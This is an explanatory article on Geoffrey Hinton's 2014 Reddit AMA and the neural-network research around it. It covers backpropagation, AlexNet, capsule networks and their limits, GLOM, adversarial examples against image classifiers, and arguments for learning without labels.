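# Geoffrey Hinton's 2014 Reddit AMA on the future of neural networks

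## The November 2014 question session and the neural networks of its time

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who has worked since the early 1970s on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. In November 2014 he held an AMA ("Ask Me Anything"), a public question session, on Reddit's machine learning forum, r/MachineLearning. Most researchers had given up on neural networks in the late 1990s, but by the time of the AMA the networks held the records in image and speech recognition, and people wanted to know what Hinton thought would come next.

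His answers are known from published accounts, chiefly two December 2014 articles on KDnuggets, a data science news site. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *Geoff Hinton AMA*. The other article is *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*. Both quote selectively, taking a sentence or two from an answer and often omitting the question. Their coverage partly overlaps, but only Lipton reports an exchange about the Berkeley researcher Michael Jordan, and only the other article includes a five-year forecast. Hinton may have qualified some of the blunter remarks in adjacent sentences that neither writer quoted.

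At the time, Hinton was an emeritus University Professor at Toronto, from July 2014, and a half-time Distinguished Researcher at Google, from March 2013 (Hinton, 2015, *Curriculum Vitae*). He had joined Google when it bought his start-up, DNNresearch. His first degree was in experimental psychology, and his doctorate, from Edinburgh, was in artificial intelligence. In an interview with Galanos (2024) for a history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that nearly everyone there had told him neural networks were a waste of time, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how little a network with one layer of adjustable connections could compute. He replied, then and later, that they had shown no such limits for networks with more layers.

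People asked about the details of particular networks, the brain, how to do research, and Hinton himself. When one person asked whether big new ideas or computing power mattered more, Hinton said he would rather not choose. Asked for his greatest success at Google, he named the internship in which his student Navdeep Jaitly took a speech network built by two other Toronto students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, and moved it into Google's own system. He said that if he taught his online course again, he would split it in two and give the advanced half much more on machine translation. He also said he had decided very young that much of what teachers and other children believed was nonsense, which he thought was good training for a scientist.

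### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the output of one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In 2014, this function usually returned the sum if it was positive and zero otherwise.

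The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The layers in between are "hidden", and "deep" learning means learning with several of them. In a review for *Nature* published six months after the AMA, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrated the need for depth with the Samoyed, a white dog. Two photographs of a Samoyed may differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position may look nearly alike. A single layer working on raw pixels cannot classify both Samoyed photographs as the same animal and the wolf as a different one. A deep network can do so in stages. Early layers typically respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and even later ones to parts of objects.

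Nobody sets the weights by hand. The network starts with weights that are more or less random, produces an answer, and the training program measures the error, that is, the distance between this answer and the right one. Backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed. Call the error E. For the weight w on the connection from unit j to unit k, the rule is

∂E/∂w = yⱼ × ∂E/∂zₖ

where yⱼ is the output of unit j and zₖ is the sum arriving at unit k. The left-hand side is the rate at which the error would grow if the weight grew slightly. Running the network forwards gives yⱼ. The other factor comes from running it backwards. At the last layer the program gets it by comparing the output with the right answer. For a hidden unit, it takes the same quantity from every unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the total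 by the slope of the hidden unit's own function. Suppose that yⱼ is 2 and ∂E/∂zₖ is 0.3. The product is 0.6, so a larger weight would mean a larger error, and the program lowers the weight a little. It does this for all the weights at once, averaging over a small batch of examples, and then moves on to the next batch until the error stops falling.

Several groups found this procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1986 paper that Hinton wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what it could learn. It then fell out of use. According to LeCun and colleagues, researchers commonly assumed that adjusting the weights step by step would leave them stuck at poor settings that no small change could improve. This rarely happens with large networks. Hinton complained to Galanos that for years people believed in the problem because it was plausible and never tested it.

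In supervised learning, people label the data beforehand, marking one picture as a house and another as a car. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which the data supply the targets, as when a network has to predict the next word of a text and its guess is checked against the actual word. Around 2006 a group that included Hinton revived interest in deep networks by using unsupervised methods to give the weights a sensible starting point before training on labels. By 2014 plain supervised training with backpropagation had overshadowed this work. It was winning the competitions, helped by larger labelled datasets and faster computers.

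### The state of the field in late 2014

The most important competition was the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses per photograph and scored an error only if all five were wrong. In 2012 Hinton entered with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network, soon known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, a Tokyo team using hand-designed image features, had 26.2%. Hinton later told Galanos that AlexNet was how "the dam broke". The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes 2012 as a turning point. The entry lists support this, with the vast majority of teams using networks of the same type in 2013 and almost all doing so in 2014.

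AlexNet was a convolutional network, meaning that it applied the same small feature detectors at every position in an image and so did not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with five convolutional layers and, in total, 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers. Pooling followed some of these layers. It replaced neighbouring detector outputs with a single value, here the largest, and so discarded exact position. The winning error fell quickly after 2012, reaching 6.7% by 2014. In 2015, a year after the AMA, a network called ResNet brought it to 3.57%, below the 5% or so that a trained human manages. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, with the error at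 2.25%.

Language was further behind. The standard way to model text was still to count how often short sequences of words occurred. This quickly becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 80,000 words allows about 500 trillion different three-word sequences. Neural networks avoid the problem by representing each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar lists, so what the network learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Wednesday". In June 2014, *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* added a network of this kind to a conventional English-French translation system, as one component among several. The network's vocabulary was limited to the 15,000 most frequent words in each language.

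Three months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used neural networks for the whole translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. One network turned an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and a second turned that list into French, word by word. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Five such pairs of networks working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 33.3 for a conventional baseline and 37.0 for the best system then available. Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised the score of their translations from 25.9 to 30.6, for reasons the team could not fully explain.

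Each pair of networks had 384 million weights, about six times as many as AlexNet, and could only translate English into French. It replaced any word outside its vocabulary with the marker UNK, so the name of the Audi board member Ulrich Hackenberg came out as "Ulrich UNK". Another paper from that September, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), described the approach as quite new and promising. Large language models, the very large networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, did not yet exist. The networks that dealt with language were small by comparison, and each had one purpose.

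A result from the month before the AMA particularly impressed Hinton. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network to a separate memory, somewhat as a computer's processor connects to its working memory. All three worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. An ordinary computer reads one memory address at a time, and backpropagation cannot train a network through an all-or-none choice like that. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads a weighted average of the contents of all the addresses, usually with most of the weight on one. A small change in the weighting then makes a small change in the result, so backpropagation can train the network as usual.

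Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes and made a near-correct copy of one of 120. A standard network with no separate memory failed soon after 20. In another test, the Neural Turing Machine received 20 items, each with a numerical priority, and learned to output the top 16 in order. Hinton said in the AMA that it was very impressive to get a network to "invent a sorting algorithm", and that for the first time he believed deep learning would be capable of real reasoning before long. The algorithm was modest, though nobody had programmed it. When Graves and colleagues examined the memory, they found that the network stored each item at a location roughly proportional to its priority and then read the locations in order.

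The fourth, less welcome result came in December 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet classified a series of different pictures as ostriches after such changes. The altered images, which researchers call adversarial examples, also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. In one test with handwritten digits, a smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool a larger one, but none of those with stronger random noise. The fault was therefore not limited to one network's particular weights. It persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*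 (2026) indicates.

### Hype, the brain and Michael Jordan

Press coverage had grown excited as records fell every year, and a month before the AMA Michael Jordan, one of the most respected figures in machine learning, had tried to calm it down. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), an interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he said that deep learning was largely a new name for the neural networks of the 1980s. He called the idea that it rested on an understanding of the brain "patently false". Its "neurons", he said, were cartoons that computed a weighted sum and applied a simple function, which statisticians had been doing since the 1950s under the name of logistic regression. Real neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which deep-learning systems lacked. Jordan also thought it pretty clear that the brain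 did nothing like backpropagation, the most successful method.

He was equally unenthusiastic about computer vision. Programs could now name an object in a picture, but he thought calling vision solved for that reason was like calling physics complete once the apple had fallen from the tree. On language, he doubted that Google would return anything useful if asked for the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river.

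Jordan disliked the published interview and responded on a Berkeley blog on 22 October. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a message to a university mailing list, quotes Jordan's protest that he did not consider big data a delusion at all. That passage concerns the headline and does not address the remarks about neurons.

Someone in the AMA asked Hinton about the interview. According to Lipton, Hinton shared Jordan's worry about the hype but disagreed on other points. He wrote that much of the reason for trying deep networks "did come from looking at the brain", and he responded to the point about missing spikes by citing newer models that had them.

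Hinton has a good case on the history. The alternating convolutional and pooling layers of AlexNet go back to the simple and complex cells that neuroscientists had found in the visual system, and LeCun and colleagues call the inspiration direct. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and a convolutional network were given the same pictures, and activity high up in the network accounted for half of the variation in the responses of 160 neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex. But Jordan had not denied that the brain could be a source of ideas. When asked whether he would ban biology as a model, he said no, and that people should take inspiration wherever they could get it. He objected to using the brain to make claims for what the programs had achieved.

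The two men were therefore closer than the question implied, except about the brain. In the short biography at the head of the AMA, Hinton said he aimed to find an efficient learning procedure and show "that this is how the brain learns to see". A program that sorts photographs well does not establish that claim about brains. Hinton partly conceded this in another answer. He thought the success of deep learning gave a lot of credibility to the idea that people also learn many layers of features by gradual adjustment, but that researchers were probably a long way from knowing how the brain does it.

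In the same reply, he even gave a small chance that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses backpropagation. He said he would be disappointed if in five years no program could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened in it. He thought answering questions about pictures was a better test of machine intelligence than conversation, in which people are easily fooled. He expected the long-term future of the field to be something that most researchers of 2014 considered ridiculous. In a later interview he compared the future to a view in fog, clear for a few years and then hidden, but neither KDnuggets article includes this comparison. He was also unhappy with the networks that had made his name in computer vision. He called pooling a big mistake and was working on a replacement, small groups of neurons that he called capsules.

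## Pooling, capsules and what became of them

In the AMA, Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and the fact that it worked so well "a disaster". KDnuggets quotes the remark without an explanation, but his later papers contain one. Pooling discards exact position, and Hinton wanted networks to keep the whole pose of each thing they detected, meaning its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer. Pooling's success was presumably a disaster because it gave other researchers little reason to look for something better.

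### What pooling discards

If an eye detector gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.0 and 0.2 at four neighbouring positions, pooling passes on only the largest value, 0.9. If the eye moves one place along, the outputs might become 0.1, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the pooled value is still 0.9. One pooling layer loses very little information about position. But networks stack several, and a unit near the top may cover most of a face and receive little more than the information that there are two eyes, a nose and a mouth. If the mouth and one of the eyes swap places, a person sees at once that something is wrong, but the inputs to that unit barely change, so the network may still classify the picture as a face. How often this happens depends on the network, because a few rounds of pooling leave a coarse map from which later layers can learn that mouths are usually below noses.

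There is still a good case for pooling. A program that only has to name the cat in a photograph should ignore small shifts in the cat's position. Pooling over two-by-two squares also leaves the next layer with a quarter as many numbers to process. Jumbled faces are rare in photographs, so a network that cannot recognise them does almost as well in a contest like ImageNet, which AlexNet won easily using pooling.

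The objection is stronger for changes in viewpoint. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) pointed out that convolutional networks have a built-in way to handle shifts, because they apply each detector everywhere, but have none for rotation, scaling or skew. Handling these the same way would require a copy of each detector for every combination of rotation, size and skew, so ten settings of each would mean 1,000 copies. The alternative is to add training images, but the number needed grows just as fast.

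Hinton also thought that people see in terms of pose. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) describes a task in which people imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and point to the remaining corners. They typically point to four, arranged in a square about halfway up, but there are six. Hinton argues that people describe a shape relative to axes they have assigned to it, and lose track of even a cube when they have to use unfamiliar axes. The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* recounts a similar demonstration for the *New York Times* with a pyramid sawn in half. Hinton said that two tenured professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had struggled to put it back together.

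### How capsules work

Capsules were Hinton's main project at the time of the AMA. He wanted to replace the unstructured layers of a network with groups of neurons more like the columns of cells in the cortex. An early version dates from 2011, but someone had to supply the geometry. Sabour and colleagues built the first complete system in 2017.

Each of their capsules outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that what the capsule detects is present, and its direction represents the pose and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. If a nose tilts, for example, the arrow should turn but keep its length.

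Capsules in one layer represent parts, and capsules in the next layer represent wholes. In an interview with Smith (2021), *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research and the Future*, Hinton used a face as an example. A possible eye indicates where the face should be, and so does a possible nose. If the two positions match, there is probably a face, whereas in a jumbled face they would not.

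These indications are called votes. Part i computes its vote for whole j by multiplying its own output uᵢ by a matrix Wᵢⱼ:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The network learns the matrix by backpropagation. The matrix represents the spatial relation between a part and the whole, such as a nose being in the middle of a face, which is the same from any viewpoint.

Each part then divides its support among the wholes. The shares, or coupling coefficients, add up to 1 and depend on scores bᵢⱼ:

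cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

All the scores start at zero, so the shares start equal. Each whole adds up the votes for it, multiplied by their coupling coefficients, to get a total sⱼ. A squashing function keeps the direction of this total and brings its length to between 0 and 1:

vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|)

The result vⱼ is the output of the whole. The program then adds the scalar product of the vote and this output, which measures their agreement, to the score bᵢⱼ. The product is large if both arrows are long and point the same way, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposite directions. The new scores give new coupling coefficients for the next round of routing. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the program recalculates the coupling coefficients for every image.

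In a small example, two parts vote on two wholes, A and B. Both parts vote (1, 0) for A. For B, one votes (0, 1) and the other (0, −1), as two parts of a jumbled face might. Every coupling coefficient starts at 0.50. The total for A is 0.50 × (1, 0) + 0.50 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which has length 1, and squashing halves it to (0.5, 0). The votes for B cancel out, so its output is zero. Each part therefore has an agreement of 0.5 with A and 0 with B. Its new coupling to A is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 1.65 / 2.65 ≈ 0.62, and its coupling to B falls to 0.38. A second round raises the coupling to A to about 0.75. In the third round, the output of A reaches a length of 0.69, and the output of B is still zero.

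*Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021) proved a flaw that the same example can illustrate. If every vote changes sign, the output of A points the other way, but its length and all the coupling coefficients stay the same. Since the network classifies by length alone, it cannot tell an input from its negative. This problem affects deeper layers of capsules but not the first, whose inputs are never negative. Peer and colleagues fixed it by adding a learned constant to each total, which also made deep capsule networks easier to train.

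### The 2017 results

Sabour and colleagues first tried their network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Its error rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights, a difference of 14 images. Some of the improvement came from an extra training task, in which the network had to redraw each digit from the output of the correct capsule. Without this task, three rounds of routing did no better than one (0.35% and 0.34%).

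Two harder tests give better evidence, and the convolutional network used pooling in both. In one, each image contained two digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. The capsule network got 5.2% wrong, while the convolutional network got 8.1% wrong despite having twice as many weights. Extra rounds of routing did help here, since the capsule network got 7.5% wrong with a single round. In the other test, both networks trained on digits that had only been shifted and then had to recognise slightly rotated, stretched or skewed ones. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, though they had been equally good on shifted digits. Hinton's argument about viewpoint implied this advantage.

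Capsules did less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues thought this was partly because a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for that. They thought capsules were the better approach in principle but would probably need "a lot more small insights" to overtake a highly developed technology.

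### Why capsules did not scale

Many researchers took up the idea and changed the routing, the depth and the layers that feed the capsules. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy of any capsule design on ImageNet by then was 60.07%. This counts only the first guess, so it is a stricter measure than the ImageNet contest's, which allows five. A model based on the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reached 90.88%. The capsule result was from 2019 and the transformer result from 2022, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the best convolutional networks were already far above 60% in 2019. Nobody had shown that the original 2017 design worked on ImageNet at all.

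To find out why, Mitterreiter and colleagues built 121 capsule architectures of various sizes and tested them on distorted digits and on CIFAR-10. They looked for the tree of parts and wholes that routing should produce, and found no sign of one. If there were such a tree, a capsule should send its output to different wholes in different images. But in a network with four routing layers, capsules in the two middle layers had on average fewer than two effective destinations out of 16, so the route was almost the same for every image. The lengths of the outputs should also have stayed the same when a digit was rotated or shifted, but they changed, and stronger distortions changed them more.

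They also found that many capsules were dead, with an output close to zero for every image. In one network, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead, and in other experiments the figure rose to 84%. Backpropagation cannot revive them, because it barely changes the weights of a capsule with almost no output. If those weights are also small, hardly any of the error signal gets back to the capsule.

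The most damaging result was that networks with all the coupling coefficients fixed at the same value classified images more accurately than networks that routed by agreement. These experiments used the 2017 algorithm, and other kinds of capsule might avoid its problems. But many later designs calculate the coefficients in a similar way, and Mitterreiter and colleagues expect them to have similar problems.

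Transformers do something rather like routing, with less memory. They also use the similarity between vectors to determine how strongly one influences another. In capsule routing, each part divides a fixed amount of support among the wholes, so a whole may receive almost none. In a transformer, the shares each vector receives add up to 1, so no vector is left with almost no input.

### Are capsules harder to fool?

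Hinton said in the AMA that capsules might be harder to fool than other networks with the slightly altered images of Szegedy and colleagues. This was a reasonable hope, because to make a capsule network mistake a bus for an ostrich, an alteration would have to make many parts agree on the pose of an ostrich, which sounds harder than raising a single score. In some early tests, including one by Hinton and two colleagues in 2018, capsule networks were more robust.

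Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, used four attacks to compare capsule and convolutional networks that were equally accurate on unaltered images. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. The boundary attack starts with a heavily altered image and gradually moves it closer to the original, using only the network's answers. The universal attack searches for a single pattern that makes the network misclassify many images. The table gives the average size of the change each attack needed, so a larger number means the network was harder to fool.

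| Attack | MNIST digits, convolutional | MNIST digits, capsule | CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | CIFAR-10 photographs, capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 | 3.26 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 | 11.45 | 2.45 | 2.70 |

Capsule networks were harder to fool than convolutional ones with all four attacks on images of digits, but easier to fool with three of the four on photographs. Results were mixed for images of clothing and house numbers. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily" as convolutional ones, which is fair overall, although the results depended a lot on the images and the attack.

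Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, found a likely reason for the earlier good results. A standard attack on CIFAR-10 images reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to zero and a capsule network's from 92.8% to 17.3%. Such attacks use the gradient to find the small change to an image that would increase the error most. Gu and colleagues suspected that the rounds of routing obscured the gradient without making the network more reliable. They therefore attacked the votes directly, before routing, and accuracy fell to 4.83%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A version of their attack also got past a defence that flags an image if the capsule network cannot redraw it properly. Hinton had said only that capsules might be harder to fool, and in general they are not.

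### Hinton's verdict and GLOM

By 2021 Hinton had largely given up on the original design. He told Smith that a circle in a drawing might be a left eye, a right eye, a car wheel or a doorknob, so it has to vote for all the things it could be part of. Each whole then receives many votes, nearly all of them wrong. Routing was an attempt to send each vote to a whole that could use it, and Hinton said it was "complicated to make it work". In a 2019 version, he and his colleagues used a transformer to let the parts influence each other before voting. If there is a triangle in the right place for a nose, the network becomes more confident that the circle is an eye, and the circle stops voting for cars.

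Hinton was blunter in his 2021 paper, writing that capsules had achieved some successes on small datasets "with considerable effort" but had not scaled well. He said they lacked "the signature of really practical ideas" such as transformers, "which just want to work". He blamed the decision to reserve each capsule for one type of part, because someone then has to decide whether an eye and a car headlight are the same type. A shared capsule does not show whether the part belongs to a face or a car, while separate capsules prevent the network from using what the two parts have in common. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Galanos asked Hinton about his major contributions. His list included Boltzmann machines, an early type of network that he called "a great idea that never worked that well", but not capsules.

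The 2021 paper proposed a replacement called GLOM, in which no capsule is reserved for a particular type of part or object. Every small patch of the image has its own column of about five vectors, one for each level of detail. For a patch on someone's nostril, they might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels above and below, and the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. The neighbours' weights come from the same formula as coupling coefficients, with similarity as the score, so similar neighbours count for more. Neighbouring vectors that are already alike should therefore become more alike, until all the patches on a face have the same face vector. These patches would form an "island" containing smaller islands for the nose and the mouth, and together the islands would form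 the tree of parts and wholes. An eye and a headlight could have similar but not identical vectors, so nobody has to decide whether they are the same type.

GLOM was only a proposal, and according to its first sentence, the paper "does not describe a working system". *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) reports experiments with a small variant, eGLOM, in which the parts were ellipses. The idea has produced few results on ordinary photographs. Modi and Rawat, in the preprint *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (October 2026), still call an implementation "elusive". When they trained their own earlier system to classify images, its internal vectors became too alike, and it failed completely at dividing an image into objects. They now propose storing the relation between a part and a whole as a fixed angle between two vectors. They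 say a new version can do what the old one could not, and they show it dividing a face into five levels, but they leave the measurements to a later paper. The experiments they do describe use no images, only vectors for one whole and three parts.

In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) note that capsule networks "have largely been forgotten". They generated images of lines, characters and words with a known pose for every part, so they could test separately how well a network finds the parts in an image and how well it assembles them into wholes. When it had to learn from raw images, the 2017 capsule network needed far more examples than a small modern convolutional network. When both received information about the parts, they did about equally well. The capsule network's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts, which it leaves to ordinary convolutional layers. Its new idea,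 routing, gave it no advantage in assembling them. A transformer designed for unordered sets, with at least two layers, assembled parts with less than a tenth of the error of any other network they tried.

### Position in current vision models

Hinton was right that vision networks could do without the kind of pooling he disliked, but capsules did not replace it. The modern convolutional network in Levi and van der Wilk's experiments has no layers that pick the largest of several neighbouring values. It shrinks the image by applying some of its detectors only at every second position or so. This still lowers the resolution, but the network learns what to keep. It also receives each pixel's coordinates as extra input.

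Vision transformers, the other main type, cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector and add information about where the patch was. As Modi and Rawat note, the patches can then pass through all the layers without losing spatial resolution, though some versions merge neighbouring patches. Neither type of network has the explicit representation of pose that capsules were meant to provide, so both have to learn from examples how an object looks from different angles.

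Pooling has survived at the end of the network. Levi and van der Wilk's convolutional network averages each feature over the whole image just before its output, and their transformer does the same over its set of parts. This discards position more thoroughly than AlexNet's pooling did, but only after the earlier layers have used it.

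## Learning without labels and the brain as a guide

Hinton was also dissatisfied with how networks learned. The best networks in 2014 learned from labeled examples, but he had argued for years that people must learn mostly without labels, because nobody tells them the right answer often enough.

### The counting argument

He supported this with arithmetic. In *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, a set of slides from around the time of the AMA, he wrote that a person has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) and lives for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At those figures, a brain that had to learn all its connections would have to set 100,000 of them every second.

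Labels cannot supply that much information. Hinton (2006) pointed out in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* that a label provides at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible classes, measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet contest, a label provides at most about 10 bits. Even if each connection needed only one bit, a child whose parents named an object every second, day and night, would get a ten-thousandth of the information required.

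The senses provide much more information. In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (Hinton, 2005), he estimated that a good learning algorithm could extract millions of bits per second from visual experience. The same paper considers whether evolution set the connections in advance. Natural selection works on fitness, a single number for each animal, so it gains very little information from each lifetime. Hinton bet that evolution had mainly supplied the learning algorithm. In that paper he counted only the visual system, with about 10¹³ synapses and a few hundred million seconds of seeing. Even so, tens of thousands of connections would have to be set per second.

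The argument's weak point is the assumption that every connection needs its own bit. AlexNet's 1.2 million labels came to about 12 million bits for 60 million weights, and this was enough to train it. Hinton allowed for this in his lectures, where he said that labels could not be enough unless the weights were highly redundant. But the child with the tireless parents has too few bits by a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of five for AlexNet. The argument makes it very likely that brains learn mostly without labels, though it does not show how.

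### From reconstructing images to predicting words

In 2006, Hinton proposed learning features from the images first and using the labels only at the end. In photographs of dogs, the position, size, shape and colour of the dog explain much of how the pixels vary together. A network that has learned such features needs only a little more information to learn the word "dog".

He trained one layer at a time. The program shows the network an image, switches each feature detector on or off accordingly, and then uses the detectors to reconstruct the image. The weight between pixel i and detector j changes by

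Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩recon)

The first term in the brackets is how often the pixel and the detector are on together for real images, and the second is the same frequency for reconstructions. The constant ε sets the speed of learning. If the two are on together for 30% of the real images but only 20% of the reconstructions, the weight goes up. The rule uses no labels. Once a layer has learned, its outputs serve as the data for the next layer. After all the layers have learned, backpropagation uses labels to adjust the whole network slightly. On a version of the MNIST digits that gave no information about which pixels were neighbours, the best published error rate for backpropagation alone was 1.6%. Hinton's method reduced it to about 1.12%.

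Large language models also learn from unlabelled data, but they get their targets more simply. For the sentence "The dog buried its bone in the garden", the model receives "The" and has to predict "dog", then receives "The dog" and has to predict "buried", and so on, so the eight words provide seven targets. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If it gave "buried" a probability of 0.01, the error is about 6.6 bits, and if it gave 0.5, the error is 1 bit. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights as usual.

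With a vocabulary of 80,000 words, the next word provides at most 16 bits of information, not much more than a label. But such targets need no human labeling, so there can be vastly more of them. In an interview with Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton put the number of training examples for current models at a trillion. For a model with a trillion weights, that is as much as 16 bits per weight, about 80 times what AlexNet got from its labels.

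Hinton had tried the idea himself in the 1980s. He told Mitchell about a "tiny language model" that learned two family trees from statements naming a person, a relationship and the related person. Given the first two, it had to predict the third. It had 104 training examples and 8 test examples. The network represented each person by six numbers, some of which stood for nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nobody had supplied those categories. Hinton said a referee later told him that this example had persuaded *Nature* to publish the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

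Large language models support Hinton's view of where the information comes from. Their training also follows his order, with a lot of unlabelled data first and a small amount of human guidance afterwards. He told Mitchell that a fraction of a million examples of human feedback was enough to make ChatGPT's behaviour much better. The training objective is also close to the one he wanted. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a model that predicts words well has learned to generate text, much as he had wanted networks to learn to generate images.

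Hinton was wrong about the method. Language models train all their layers together with backpropagation, rather than learning layer by layer or reconstructing their input. He had once considered backpropagation "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines, and in the 1980s he thought so little of it that he withdrew as an author of a book mainly about it. He told Mitchell that even after AlexNet his group did not really realise that neural networks would work for language, although their first impressive example had been about language. In a 2018 lecture quoted in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026), he said that it worked much better to start with a system that had "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

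None of this shows that children learn as language models do. Someone who heard or read 100 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 30 years, a thousandth of the trillion that Hinton mentioned. The counting argument was about sensory input, and most of what a child senses is not text.

### Backpropagation and the cortex

In the AMA, Hinton saw the success of deep learning as support for the idea that brains learn by gradual adjustment, or stochastic gradient descent. But he saw only "a small chance" that the cortex uses backpropagation to make these adjustments, KDnuggets reports.

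Most neuroscientists would have thought it less likely than Hinton did that the brain uses backpropagation. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) quotes Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who wrote in 1989 that this was unlikely. In his slides, Hinton lists three reasons to agree with Crick and then tries to answer them.

Neurons send spikes, whereas backpropagation works with exact numbers. Hinton replied that random spikes can represent a number with noise added, and that the noise helps a learner with far more connections than experiences because it prevents it from fitting chance patterns in the data.

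Backpropagation also requires each neuron to send two signals, its output on the way forward and its error on the way back. Hinton suggested that the error could be the speed at which the output changes. Let p be a neuron's output and d the output it should have had. If something gradually pushes the neuron towards d, its output at time t is

y(t) = p + t(d − p)

and the rate of change is d − p. For the type of output neuron he considered, this is exactly −∂E/∂z, the quantity that backpropagation needs. A neuron with an output of 0.6 that should have been 1 would start rising at a rate of 0.4. Each synapse would then change in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron multiplied by the rate of change of the receiving one. Hinton pointed out that neuroscientists had already observed something similar, since the change in a real synapse depends on whether the receiving neuron fires just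 before or just after the sending one.

The remaining problem is that errors have to travel back through connections with the same weights as the forward ones, and a neuron has no access to other neurons' weights. If each layer has learned to reconstruct the layer below, its return connections are roughly suitable, and Hinton thought the brain's redundancy might make up for any missing ones. He was not very sure of this, and introduced that part of the talk with "this is where the woffle starts".

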